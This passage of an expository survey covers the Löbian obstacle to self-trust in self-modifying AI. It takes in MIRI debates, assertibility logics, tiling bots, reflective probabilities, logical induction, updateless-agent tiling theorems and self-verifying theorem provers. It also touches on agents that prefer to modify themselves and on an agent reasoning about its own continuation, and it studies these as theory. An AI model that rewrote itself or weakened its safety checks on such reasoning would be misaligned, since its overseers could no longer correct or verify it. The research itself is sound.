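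She also argued from a long chain of AIs, in which the first builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on up to AI number 1,000,000, whose design follows principles that nobody yet understands. Neither the first AI nor anyone today can draw a finite map of number 1,000,000's behaviour. Yet the first AI can't ignore it, because building the second is a good idea only if everything that results is good. The natural argument is that number 1,000,000 will be safe because number 999,999 builds only safe AIs, having itself been built by an AI that builds only safe AIs. She contrasted this with ordinary program verification, where one might show that a loop ends because some variable gets smaller on each pass.

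This is a good reply if the parent wants a child that is cleverer than itself, as the Vingean principle assumes. It is weaker for the many changes that don't alter what the program does. Another commenter asked Fallenstein to imagine an AI that bakes cakes with a robotic arm inside a box, which also contains a puppy and a red button that kills the puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may also rewrite its own code, including the module, if the module approves. Would the module object to replacing bubble sort, a slow sorting routine, with the faster merge sort?

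The answer depends on what the module has to prove. It can prove that both routines always return the same list and so, if speed makes no difference, that the new program will do what the old one would have done. That is enough if the module only checks whether a rewrite makes things worse. But if it must prove that the rewritten program will never press the button, it has to establish that the program's later judgements will be right. Those are the module's own judgements too, so it meets the obstacle even though only the sorting routine has changed.

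Steinhardt said that his real objection was the lack of concrete examples. He found the argument from Löb's theorem very abstract, and his experience of AI and verification suggested the opposite conclusion. Fallenstein answered that she could give toy models that run into the obstacle, but not a real-world self-rewriting AI that did, because nobody could write down any general AI that operated in the real world. That was a fair answer, but the relevance of the toy models remained a matter of judgement.

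### Whether the child must reason as strongly

Most improvements an engineer would recognise leave the basic standards of reasoning unchanged. One commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement listed as examples faster computers, better algorithms for search and data compression, and even improved statistical techniques. Löb's theorem seemed relevant to him only if an agent has to argue that one set of fundamental standards is better than another.

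Christiano thought this seriously understated the problem. He said the question is when an agent can believe that its own operation will lead to good outcomes, and that this arises even if the agent never changes. His example was an agent offered $10 to kill itself. The agent can prove that $10 is useful. But to prove that staying alive is useful, it would have to prove that its own later decisions will be good ones, and by Löb's theorem it can't, so it may take the money. The premise that the child reasons at least as strongly as the parent is hard to deny here, because the "child" is the same agent tomorrow.

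A more promising response keeps the standard fixed and leaves trusting T to the designers. A reader of the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposed that the parent need only establish that the child takes no action without a proof in T that the action is safe, and that it builds no successor without the same restrictions. The parent can check both by reading the child's code, without ever having to conclude that what T proves is true. The designers, who do trust T, can draw that conclusion from outside for every descendant.

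This rule doesn't violate Löb's theorem, but it has drawbacks. The reader asked whether stopping every descendant from improving its fundamental logic was too severe. The rule also doesn't require agents to be useful, so a line of agents that only builds successors forever would comply with it. And although the designers have permitted the parent to build the child, the parent still has no reason of its own to think that doing so is a good idea.

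A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* made a similar suggestion for AIs that learn. He thought the obstacle mattered for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but he was more excited about research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and still leaves the AI general enough to become very powerful. If such an AI could do what people need, nobody would have to solve the harder problem first.

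A fixed standard would be dangerous if it were the wrong one. An AI whose designers left out a valid way of reasoning might regard that reasoning as a mistake and build successors that do too. In his Arbital essay, Christiano doubts that this would happen, because an effective reasoner will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions. He adds that people trust themselves, to the extent that they do, because they have seen how trustworthy they are, not because of an axiom. But this reassurance holds only if the AI is free to revise its standards, so it can't be combined with the reader's proposal, which guarantees safety by forbidding such revisions.

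### What people can do and what anyone can explain

Many of the objections in 2013 assumed that MIRI was predicting that real AIs would get stuck. Yudkowsky wrote that the paper didn't claim that the difficulty would block AI or that its formalism would be good for an actual AI. He described it as an attempt to start on a vague problem by inventing a simple model in which something definite goes wrong. He had used formal logic because it came with ready-made tools for self-reference, and he agreed that it was a poor way to represent most of the real world.

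He compared this with computer chess. Someone who can't describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a program that plays well on a real computer, even though that description is very far from Deep Blue. Likewise, he argued, anyone who can't solve the simple problems in the paper must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. One commenter thought this was too strong. The analogy also assumes that the idealised problem is a simplification of the real one, as it is in chess. Steinhardt and Sinick doubted that assumption, and Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't be certain the analogy held.

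In 2013 Yudkowsky made a larger concession about the formalism when he wrote that Christiano's work suggested the obstacle might well disappear if an agent's probabilities could be very slightly imprecise. So he already accepted that the obstacle might depend on the choice of model. He didn't think this made the work pointless, since one finds out such things by understanding the obstacle. Elsewhere in the discussion he said that the Löb problem was not a "top-priority scary thing", and that he expected the real danger to come from problems with self-reference in general, because they could make an AI's goals unstable.

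Christiano's own defence was more modest. He agreed with Steinhardt that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of his result, but said nobody had a formal framework that could capture reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He accused Steinhardt of arguing, in effect, that a problem can't be important if people already solve it in practice. Steinhardt denied this and said that human reasoning seems so far from running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems that the theorems are a strange place to start.

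The commenter who had listed ordinary improvements gave a more careful version of the argument from people. He argued that evolution produced reasoners who don't stumble over Löb's theorem, so the people who build advanced AI will probably do so too, whether or not MIRI works on the problem. Christiano objected that one could have said the same about logic, since people reasoned well enough before anyone formalised deduction, yet formalising it was worthwhile. The commenter replied that he did not object to the research and claimed only that AI would either not need a solution or get one in the ordinary course of development.

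Both of them could be right. People manage well enough in practice, which is good evidence that the obstacle needn't cripple a capable reasoner and counts against the premise that only proof is good enough. But it doesn't explain when or why people's trust in themselves is reasonable, or how to build a machine whose trust is reasonable for the same reasons. Christiano said that switching to probabilities "softens the impossibility proofs" without supplying proofs that anything works.

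His later Arbital essay comes close to the commenter's view. He expects researchers to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and thinks they could otherwise safely delegate it to such an AI. He argues that an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do can estimate the value of building a successor as it would anything else. It would be about as cautious as it should be, because it cares about the same outcomes and knows how reliable its own judgement is. This seems right for an AI that already has the right values and an accurate view of its own reliability. But Fallenstein was worried about an AI that might lose those values while improving itself, and about how anyone would know.

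## Trust that does not rest on proving one's own soundness

Christiano's answer relies on an agent that knows how reliable its own judgement is, but doesn't include a way to build one. Some people have tried to describe such an agent by changing what it has to prove before it relies on a successor, while others have replaced proof with probability. Explaining the agent's trust without assuming it has turned out to be much harder than escaping Löb's theorem, which is fairly easy.

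### Acting on what is assertible

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) starts with a case where the obstacle appears without the machine building a successor. A machine is allowed to take some action once it has proved a sentence A. To save time, it builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system and reports when it has found one of A. The machine still can't act on the report, because it knows only □A and needs □A → A to conclude A. It has to ask for the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

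Letting the machine act on □A as well as on A isn't enough to fix the problem. The machine might prove "A or □A" without proving either half. Or it might need a general claim, "for every n, A(n)", but be able to prove only that each instance has a proof.

Weaver therefore adds a new predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Write JA for "A is assertible". The axioms for J include these:

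- A → JA.
- J(A → B) → (JA → JB).
- If JA(n) holds for every n, then J(for every n, A(n)).

Weaver accepts the axiom A → JA because he reads statements constructively, so that claiming A already means having a justification for A, and anyone who has a justification should be able to recognise it as one. The corresponding principle for □, that whatever is true is provable, is false. For related reasons, he doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. He also leaves out JA → A, since accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that use JA → A.

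We can extend a system containing PA with the axioms for J and one more axiom stating that all the others are assertible. The enlarged system proves that its axioms are assertible and that its rule of inference preserves assertibility, so it proves that all its theorems are assertible. It therefore proves □C → JC for every C, where □ means provable in the enlarged system itself. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because its hypothesis is □C → C.

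Weaver also changes the rule for acting so that JA permits whatever A permits. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine infers JA and acts. "A or □A" is no longer a problem either, because A and □A each imply JA.

The machine never concludes that A is true, so someone else has to know that acting on JA is safe. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false sentence of arithmetic assertible. But he proves this from outside the system and assumes soundness. Consistency would not be enough, because if the designers started from Solovay's PA*, which is consistent but unsound, the enlarged system would prove that 1 + 2 = 5 is assertible, and the machine would act on it.

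A parent can also trust an assistant that only reports proofs more easily than a child that acts on them, because the parent has to approve in advance every judgement that an acting child might make. Weaver suggests avoiding this by letting the child think but not act. Similarly, a self-modifying machine could have parts of its code that it may not rewrite.

For a child that does act, he counts J's, where each J stands for "it is assertible that". The parent acts on a proof of the goal with κ₁ J's in front of it. Its child needs κ₂ J's, its grandchild κ₃, and so on, where each number is one more than the next. If the child acts, it has proved the goal with κ₂ J's in front. The parent trusts this proof, which adds one more J and brings the total to κ₁, so the parent can approve the child.

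No contradiction follows, because ordinary numbers satisfy any finite part of the series. But no series of whole numbers can decrease forever, so the κ's can't all be ordinary numbers. This resembles the unknown number k in parametric polymorphism, and Weaver suspects that nothing more natural will solve the problem as it stands. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) adds predicates for truth and meaningfulness and proves the larger system consistent.

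### Reasoning in one system and acting on another

According to a 2021 proposal, there was never an obstacle. An agent that reasons in a system L and acts on the results already relies on L's soundness, whether or not an axiom states that L is sound. This reliance concerns how the symbols of L relate to the world, which L itself can't express. The agent therefore acts on more than it can derive in L. If it relies on its own proofs in L, it has the same reason to rely on another agent's proofs in L.

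A critic replied that the agent's working commitments then form a larger system, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. The agent can rely on a child that uses L, but a child with the agent's own commitments uses L′, and the agent has no belief that L′ is sound. This repeats the step down from PA+1 to PA, so the agent still lacks full self-trust.

The defence was that the child's other beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L. This works for Weaver's assistant, which only sends proofs. But the critic wanted to know how a parent could decide to leave important tasks to its child, and the proposal didn't change how the parent reasons. The critic later conceded that he had been too stubborn about this definition of trust. A parent deciding whether to let its child act still needs an answer to his question, whether or not we call that trust.

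### Logics of belief

Philosophers and computer scientists have their own logics for what agents know and believe. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) points out that most of these logics fail once agents can think about sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then C".

If □ means "the agent believes", the proof of Löb's theorem needs three conditions besides such a sentence. The agent must believe whatever follows from its beliefs by modus ponens, believe every theorem of the logic, and, whenever it believes something, believe that it believes it. The last condition, positive introspection, is provable necessitation applied to belief.

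KD45, the standard logic of belief, meets all three conditions. It also has an axiom that the agent doesn't believe ⊥, a contradiction. The logic therefore proves "if the agent believes ⊥, then ⊥". The agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥, contrary to the axiom. S5, the standard logic of knowledge, has the axiom that if the agent knows C, then C is true, for every statement C. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so the agent knows every statement, including false ones.

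Ahrenbach calls this a crash. He doesn't want to ban self-referential sentences, because people understand them, and he isn't prepared to give up the principle that only truths can be known. All logics of the usual kind share the other two conditions, so whether a logic crashes depends on positive introspection. He presents two combined logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the theorem.

Giving up positive introspection is plausible for people, who often fail to notice what they believe, but less so for a theorem prover, which can check its own proofs mechanically. Even if Löb's theorem doesn't hold for an agent's beliefs, the agent still needs some reason to think those beliefs are reliable.

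### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) makes a surprisingly small change that gets an agent to accept its own copy. A bot is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it would accept another bot, whose code it is given, as its successor. The designers want it to accept the chocolate and a wide range of successors, but every later successor must also accept the chocolate.

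A bot is *good* if every bot in every chain of successors that starts with it accepts chocolate. The obvious design accepts a successor Y if some theory T proves that Y is good. For such a bot to accept a copy of itself, T must prove that any bot T proves good really is good. If Y is a bot that refuses chocolate, this amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, which T can't prove if it is consistent.

Payor replaces "good" with another property, which one might call *certified*:

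*X is certified if X accepts chocolate and, for every successor Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is certified.*

The new bot accepts Y exactly if T proves that Y is certified. The bot is itself certified, because it accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves certified. T can prove this from the code, so the bot accepts its own copy. The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so the substitution method that produced the Löb sentence also works here. In the comments on *Working through a small tiling result*, a reader noted that Löb's theorem makes all versions of the definition equivalent. Bots that implement it differently can therefore still accept one another.

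If T is sound, every bot in the chain accepts chocolate, since each proof that a bot is certified is correct. But the bot doesn't know that T is sound, so it matters whether the designers are right that it is. Suppose they used PA*, which proves its own inconsistency and therefore proves that it proves every statement. PA* would then prove that any bot that accepts chocolate is certified, even if that bot's successor will refuse chocolate. The first bot would accept such a bot as its successor, and the chain would fail one generation later.

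Whether the method works also depends on the goal. Suppose a bot counts as certified if it either presses a button now or hands over to a successor that T proves certified. A bot that always hands over to its own copy is then certified exactly if T proves that it is. This is Henkin's sentence again, so T proves the bot certified, even though nobody ever presses the button. The chocolate example avoids this procrastination because every bot has to do its part immediately.

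Payor doesn't claim the idea is new, since someone had suggested it thirteen years earlier, and he calls it brittle. For example, the bot won't accept another bot that looks for a proof *that a proof exists* that its successor is certified. To accept it, the first bot would have to infer □C from □□C, which means trusting T after all. Payor takes this as a sign that current formal systems don't represent self-knowledge properly.

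### Being almost sure of one's own probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities faces self-reference too. Let G be the sentence "this agent assigns G a probability below 30%". If the agent assigns G a probability below 30%, G is true, and an agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would have to be certain of G. If it assigns 30% or more, G is false, and it should assign 0%.

Paul Christiano and three colleagues at MIRI proposed a way out in 2013, in a draft that *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* later examined alongside the liar paradox. They let the agent know its own probabilities as precisely as anyone likes, but not exactly. Their reflection principle states that for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

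if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

So if the agent assigns A a probability of 70%, it is certain that this probability is between 69% and 71%, and between 69.99% and 70.01%, but not that it is exactly 70%. It can now assign G a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability is extremely close to 30%, and gives a 30% chance that it is slightly below. G is the claim that the agent's probability for G is below 30%, so 30% is the right probability for G.

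A fixed-point theorem shows that some assignment of probabilities obeys the principle for all sentences at once, but it doesn't provide a way to compute one. The announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, said that resolving the Löbian obstacle would still take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. A reader objected in the comments that nobody had shown the probabilities to be definable in the language they were about. Without such a definition, the agent's statements about "P" might not be about its actual probabilities, and the principle would be of little use.

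### Where the proof of Löb's theorem breaks

Stuart Armstrong asked in 2013 whether Löb's theorem survives if "provable" becomes "has a high probability". Three rules replace the three properties of □. First, if the system proves A, it can prove that A's probability is arbitrarily close to 100%. Second, if A → B and A are both probable, so is B, though the doubts about each add up. Third, if A has a probability of at least 90%, the system is almost certain that A has a probability of at least 89.9%, or 89.99%, but not necessarily 90%. This third rule replaces provable necessitation, and its small loss of precision comes from the reflection principle.

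Suppose the system proves "if C has a probability of at least 80%, then C". As in the usual proof, let L be a sentence that is equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 90%, then C".

Now suppose that L's probability is at least 90.1%. Then the system is almost certain that it is at least 90%. It also gives a probability of at least 90.1% to L itself, which says that C follows in that case. So C's probability is not much below 90.1% and certainly above 80%, and by the hypothesis C is true. The system has proved:

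*If L has a probability of at least 90.1%, then C.*

This corresponds to step 7 of the cartoon's proof, □L → C. That step was equivalent to L, so PA had proved L and could continue. Here the corresponding statement differs from L, because L also covers the case where L's probability is between 90% and 90.1%, and the argument doesn't. One can shrink the gap to a millionth of a percentage point, but the proof works only if the gap is zero.

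That shows only that the usual proof fails. Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem that works for any system that can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 100%. Let C be 1 + 2 = 5. The system refutes C, so it can prove that C's probability is below 1%. It can therefore prove "if C has a probability of at least 80%, then C", because it can prove that the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held, the system would have to prove 1 + 2 = 5.

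This reasoning works with probabilities because the probability of a sentence limits the probability of its negation. It doesn't work in PA, where a proof of a sentence rules out a proof of its negation only if PA is consistent.

There is a price for losing the theorem. As *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes, Löbian cooperation no longer follows in any straightforward way either.

Armstrong's argument removes a reason why an agent couldn't trust itself, but it doesn't establish that any agent *should*. The statement "if C has a probability of at least 80%, then C" isn't sensible to believe in general, since about a fifth of the claims that a well-calibrated agent considers 80% likely will be false. An agent that reasons with probabilities needs a different standard of self-trust.

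### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, provides such a standard and a method for computing the probabilities. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them daily as it calculates more. One can treat each day's probabilities as prices at which traders buy and sell bets on the statements. The standard requires that no trading strategy a computer can carry out quickly can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

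Let Pₙ be the probabilities on day n, let m be some later day that depends on n, and let A₁, A₂, … be a series of sentences that a computer can easily list. Then, roughly,

Pₙ(Aₙ | Pₘ(Aₙ) > p) ≳ p.

In words, if the system learns only that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, it already gives that sentence a probability of at least about p. The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exact theorem slightly blurs the threshold p, for much the same reason that the reflection principle uses intervals. The system can trust its later probabilities without having to predict them, as the Vingean principle requires.

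This result concerns the long run, though. In the comments on *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor points out that a logical inductor can still be wrong about the safety questions that matter, as long as its errors don't continue indefinitely.

It also covers only beliefs. An agent can agree with everything its later self will believe and still want to control what that later self does. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows the standard decision theories refuses. Before the toss, such an agent expects its later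 self to be right about the coin but to make the wrong decision, so it would like to modify itself in advance.

Attempts to derive trust in actions from logical induction have met other difficulties. One result shows that, under some assumptions, an agent that acts on a logical inductor's estimates eventually trusts its own next few actions over a fixed alternative. But the alternative must be simple enough for the agent to work out beforehand. That excludes anything that reasons as well as the agent does, including the successors that made the problem interesting. The agent also gets no evidence about actions it never takes, which probably include rewriting its own code.

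### What it means for an expected-utility maximiser to tile

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* defines trust directly in terms of actions: one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The paper treats the same agent at two moments as two agents. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones, relative to some set of modifications that could remove those properties. The definition of trust also applies to a person who could alter an AI, and to an AI that could interfere with a person's decision to alter it.

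In their model, the agent has a policy, π, which assigns an action to each observation it might make. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in a particular way to certain other observations. Every self-modification has a lookalike that does not modify the agent. For example, if a robot can modify itself by altering its circuits with a soldering iron, the lookalike is pretending to alter them.

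The *effective policy*, eff(π), is π with its self-modifications replaced by their lookalikes and the forced responses written directly into the policy. It produces the same outward behaviour as π without any self-modification.

The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. They judge actions by the probabilities they had before making any observations, so they pay the $10 in counterfactual mugging. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its entire policy at once, picking the π with the highest expected utility, E(u | my policy is π). The other, UDT 1.0, considers each observation o separately and picks the action a with the highest E(u | I respond to o with a).

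Theorem 1, which is about UDT 1.1, assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. The environment may reward or punish an agent for what it does, but not for being written in C++ or for having reached its behaviour through self-modification. Some assumption like this is needed, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for tiling.

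The proof takes a few lines. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification. Because eff(π) contains none, removing self-modifications from it changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Thus π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by fairness

E(u | my policy is π) = E(u | my policy is eff(π)).

Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that does not self-modify, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. It might still do so when it is indifferent between the two.

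Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". The agent makes a single decision that settles everything it will ever do, which the Vingean principle rules out. It therefore never has to trust its later self, and it does no real reasoning about its other decisions.

### Trust by assumption

UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it decides one case at a time, but this can lead it to a poor combination of choices. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Pressing green twice earns $10, red twice earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks it will probably press red in the other round, pressing red is better in this one. It may therefore press red both times and earn $5 instead of $10, which gives it a good reason to modify itself.

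Theorem 2 excludes these cases with an assumption called *policy coordination*. It requires that if some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π\*, then for every observation, the agent judges π's action to be at least as good as π\*'s. The red-button agent violates this, because pressing green twice is a better policy but each press of green looks worse.

Suppose that at some observation o, the agent strictly prefers a self-modification to every ordinary action. By fairness, eff(π\*) is exactly as good overall as π\*. By coordination, the agent must then judge eff(π\*)'s action at o to be at least as good as the self-modification. But eff(π\*) contains only ordinary actions, so this contradicts the supposition.

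The proof is valid, but it hardly explains why the agent trusts itself, because assuming policy coordination comes close to assuming the conclusion. Demski and colleagues say that the trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Theorem 3 tries to make the agent reason about how it decides. It considers only self-modifications that force one ordinary response b to one other observation, o′. The argument then compares a self-modification at o with the ordinary actions available there:

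1. The self-modification is worth as much as its lookalike, given that the agent responds to o′ with b. (A finer version of fairness.)
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of responses, one to o and one to o′, with an ordinary action at o. (Definition of "best".)
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action at o, given that the response to o′ is *whichever one belongs to the best pair*. (Faith in joint argmax.)
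4. That response is also *whichever one the agent's own rule would pick at o′*. (Action coordination.)
5. The agent knows that it follows its own rule, so this condition tells it nothing new. What is left is the value of the best ordinary action at o. (Knowledge of its decision procedure.)

So the self-modification is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The proof satisfies the Vingean principle because the agent knows how it will choose at o′ but not what it will choose.

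Most of the trust comes from line 3, *faith in joint argmax* ("argmax" means the option with the highest value). This is the assumption that the agent values "whichever response turns out to be best" at least as highly as the specific response that is best. The assumption can fail for an agent that can make mistakes. Suppose the agent values a specific later response at 10, but values "whatever I work out to be best" at only 9 because it thinks it might miscalculate when the time comes. It then has reason to force the specific response now.

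Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before knowing which move it is. They concede that this almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't need to foresee its actions, but it has to estimate their value as accurately as if it had foreseen them.

The self-trust that the parent agent lacked is therefore now an assumption. This is still an improvement, because Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent from having this kind of faith in its own choices and being right. The remaining question is the more ordinary one of when such faith is justified.

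The proof also needs probabilities that refer to themselves, so the earlier difficulties return. Demski and colleagues note that Christiano's reflective probabilities would handle the self-reference but can't be computed. Logical induction is computable, but its early probabilities may be almost anything, and an updateless agent is supposed to act on them. To plan for its later states of belief, the agent also needs probabilities for statements that fully describe those states, and these are much longer than any statement it has considered so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such statements, but the paper leaves a full tiling theorem of this kind as a conjecture.

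### Learning to have faith

The 2026 manuscript *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace the assumption at line 3, faith in joint argmax, with something an agent could learn. It begins by letting the assumption fail by a small amount, ε. The argument uses the assumption only once, so if everything else holds exactly, the error does not grow, and the agent values a self-modification at most ε more than the best ordinary action.

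Next, the agent faces the same kind of choice repeatedly. It tests hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended action with a promised reward, and tracks whether it receives that reward. Under the manuscript's conditions, the average of ε over all rounds tends to zero, and so does the agent's average preference for modifying itself. The agent no longer has to know at the start how good its future choices will be.

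An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. This happens, for example, if it makes a serious mistake in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), because squares become rarer as the numbers grow. That may be acceptable if mistakes do little harm, but it would not reassure Fallenstein, who wanted an AI's goals to survive each of a billion changes.

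Learning still leaves other assumptions in place, including that the agent can coordinate its responses. The manuscript offers several conditions that would ensure this. In one, the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to the other, and one ordinary action at the current observation is best whatever the agent's response to the other. A weaker condition requires only that the action the agent actually takes be the best one to pair with every possible later response. The agent will then tile, but may not reach the best policy overall.

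Another approach drops these conditions but requires the agent to explore by trying every combination of responses infinitely often, though with decreasing frequency. The average reward for each combination must also stay the same over time. The agent never has to carry out an irreversible self-modification, because by fairness it can learn the same thing from the lookalike. But the lookalike has the same outward effects, so if a combination of responses would destroy something irreplaceable, the agent can't safely try it even once. An agent that makes only one decision can't explore at all.

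The results also still assume that a self-modification changes only a single response, not how the agent forms beliefs. A successor with its own logical inductor would have its own probabilities, and the original agent would need a reason to rely on them. The manuscript lists this as an open question. Deep Thought 1.0 was in the same position when it considered building Deep Thought 2.0.

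## How theorem provers and learned AI systems approve their successors

Some theorem provers, like the imaginary Deep Thought, change themselves only after checking a proof that the change is acceptable. Theorem provers are programs that check proofs in a formal system and help people find them. Engineers rely on them to verify chips and software, so it matters whether the provers themselves are correct. Jared Davis asks "who verifies the verifier?" in the dissertation *A self-verifying theorem prover*.

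### A prover that replaces its own checker

Davis's answer was Milawa, a prover that starts with a proof checker simple enough that mathematicians can read it and vouch for it. This checker accepts only very small steps, so its proofs are enormous. For example, a proof that any item in a list is smaller than the list itself contains more than 4.7 million of the pairs from which the programming language Lisp builds its data (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*).

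Milawa therefore lets its user install a new checker that accepts larger steps, such as simplifying a whole expression at once. First, the user has to prove the following to the current checker:

*Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of C, there is a proof of C that the original checker would accept.*

Milawa goes through ten of these replacements when it starts. The project's web page, *Milawa*, describes them as a chain in which people trust checker A, A verifies B, B verifies C, and so on. Moore's abstract for a talk on Davis's work, also titled *Milawa*, points out that nobody has to write out the long proofs, because Davis has proved that they exist. Weaver's machine, which had to check every line of its assistant's proof, needed a shortcut like this.

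The requirement has the form □′C → □C, where □′ refers to the new checker and □ to the original. It doesn't depend on whether C is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving it. But once the new checker accepts C, Milawa records C as a theorem, although it has established only □C. The designers built this step into the program, and it is safe only if Milawa's logic is sound. If the logic were like Solovay's PA*, which proves that it proves everything, any checker would meet the requirement, including one that accepts 1 + 2 = 5.

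Davis and Myreen used another prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 1,700 lines of Lisp at its core follow the logic correctly. They also verified the 8,200 lines of machine code that run the Lisp. Together, these results imply that Milawa never proves a false statement, however often it replaces its checker. Gödel's second theorem prevents Milawa from proving this about itself, so the assurance had to come from another system. People still have to trust HOL4, 200 unverified lines of code that allocate memory, and the physical processor.

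Milawa can approve a checker that proves exactly as much as the original, which the parent agent couldn't do for its child. Milawa only has to verify that the new checker proves nothing the old one couldn't, because people already trust that what the old one accepts is true. The drawback is that a new checker can be more convenient to use, but Milawa would reject one that could prove more, even if everything it proved was true.

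### Proving that an update is safe

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) considers an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. A cautious designer could make the system require a proof that each update is safe until the next replacement, and check that the update either leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged or removes it. The designer then needs to establish just once that the mechanism accepts only valid proofs and that what they prove is true.

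This is not enough if updates can also change the replacement mechanism. Each proof then has to cover every later update that the new mechanism would allow, so the system needs □C → C again at each generation. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that makes this possible in HOL4, which is based on higher-order logic (HOL).

Fallenstein and Kumar work with two copies of the logic. They reason in outer HOL, and inner HOL is a formal description of the same logic within it, much as PA can describe its own proofs. Kumar and others had already shown that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every structure that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model whose objects correspond to those of outer HOL. For a given statement C, their software proves that C holds if and only if it is true in this model. So if inner HOL proves C, then C holds.

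Constructing the model requires assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinity larger than that of the whole numbers, and it can't be reached by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The assumption keeps the method within the limits of Löb's theorem, because HOL doesn't prove it and proofs in inner HOL can't use it. If inner HOL may assume one such cardinal, outer HOL has to assume two. This is the same step down as from PA+2 to PA+1.

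Fallenstein and Kumar avoid running out of steps by counting updates and cardinals together. Their system installs version v only if it has a proof of this statement:

*For every t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, then v and its successors are safe for t updates.*

Suppose there are t + 1 such cardinals. Then inner HOL has a model that contains t of them, so the proof shows that v really is safe for t updates. Installing v takes one update, so the current system is safe for t + 1. The current system therefore meets the condition that it imposes on v, and v can impose the same condition on its own successor.

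This technique, model polymorphism, closely resembles the theory with the unknown number k, but here the number counts inaccessible cardinals, which are enormous infinities. The guarantee about overwriting a file therefore depends on how many of them there are. Extending the guarantee to any number of updates requires assuming that there are at least t inaccessible cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this holds in a suitable model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity that set theorists sometimes assume.

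The paper provides the logical tools but not a working operating system. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Fallenstein thought that theory alone might mislead researchers about where the engineering difficulties lie. She and Kumar did run into difficulties that the theory hadn't revealed, mainly because one definition in HOL can apply to many types of object.

It isn't clear how often provers need to reason about themselves. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a review in which John Harrison found no evidence that such reasoning had ever made an otherwise infeasible proof technique feasible, although it sometimes made proofs much faster.

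### Why Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a trained network

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the data or earn high rewards. When the model answers a question, it uses its weights to calculate which words are likely to come next, rather than deriving the answer as a theorem from axioms.

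One could still define □C as "the model outputs 'yes' when given C". PA could express this, because the model's calculations are arithmetic. But this □ may lack the properties that the proof of Löb's theorem needs. The model might output "yes" for A and for "if A, then B" but "no" for B. It might output "yes" for C but "no" for □C. So it could output "yes" for every sentence of the form "if □C, then C" and still output "no" for 1 + 2 = 5.

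That doesn't justify the model's trust in itself. A model can escape Löb's theorem by being inconsistent, and inconsistency is no reason to rely on its judgement. The theorem would become relevant again if a learned system had to prove, in a fixed formal system, that everything its successor proves is true before installing it. Otherwise people have to judge the successor by testing it, reading its code and records, and estimating how often it will fail.

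### The Darwin Gödel Machine

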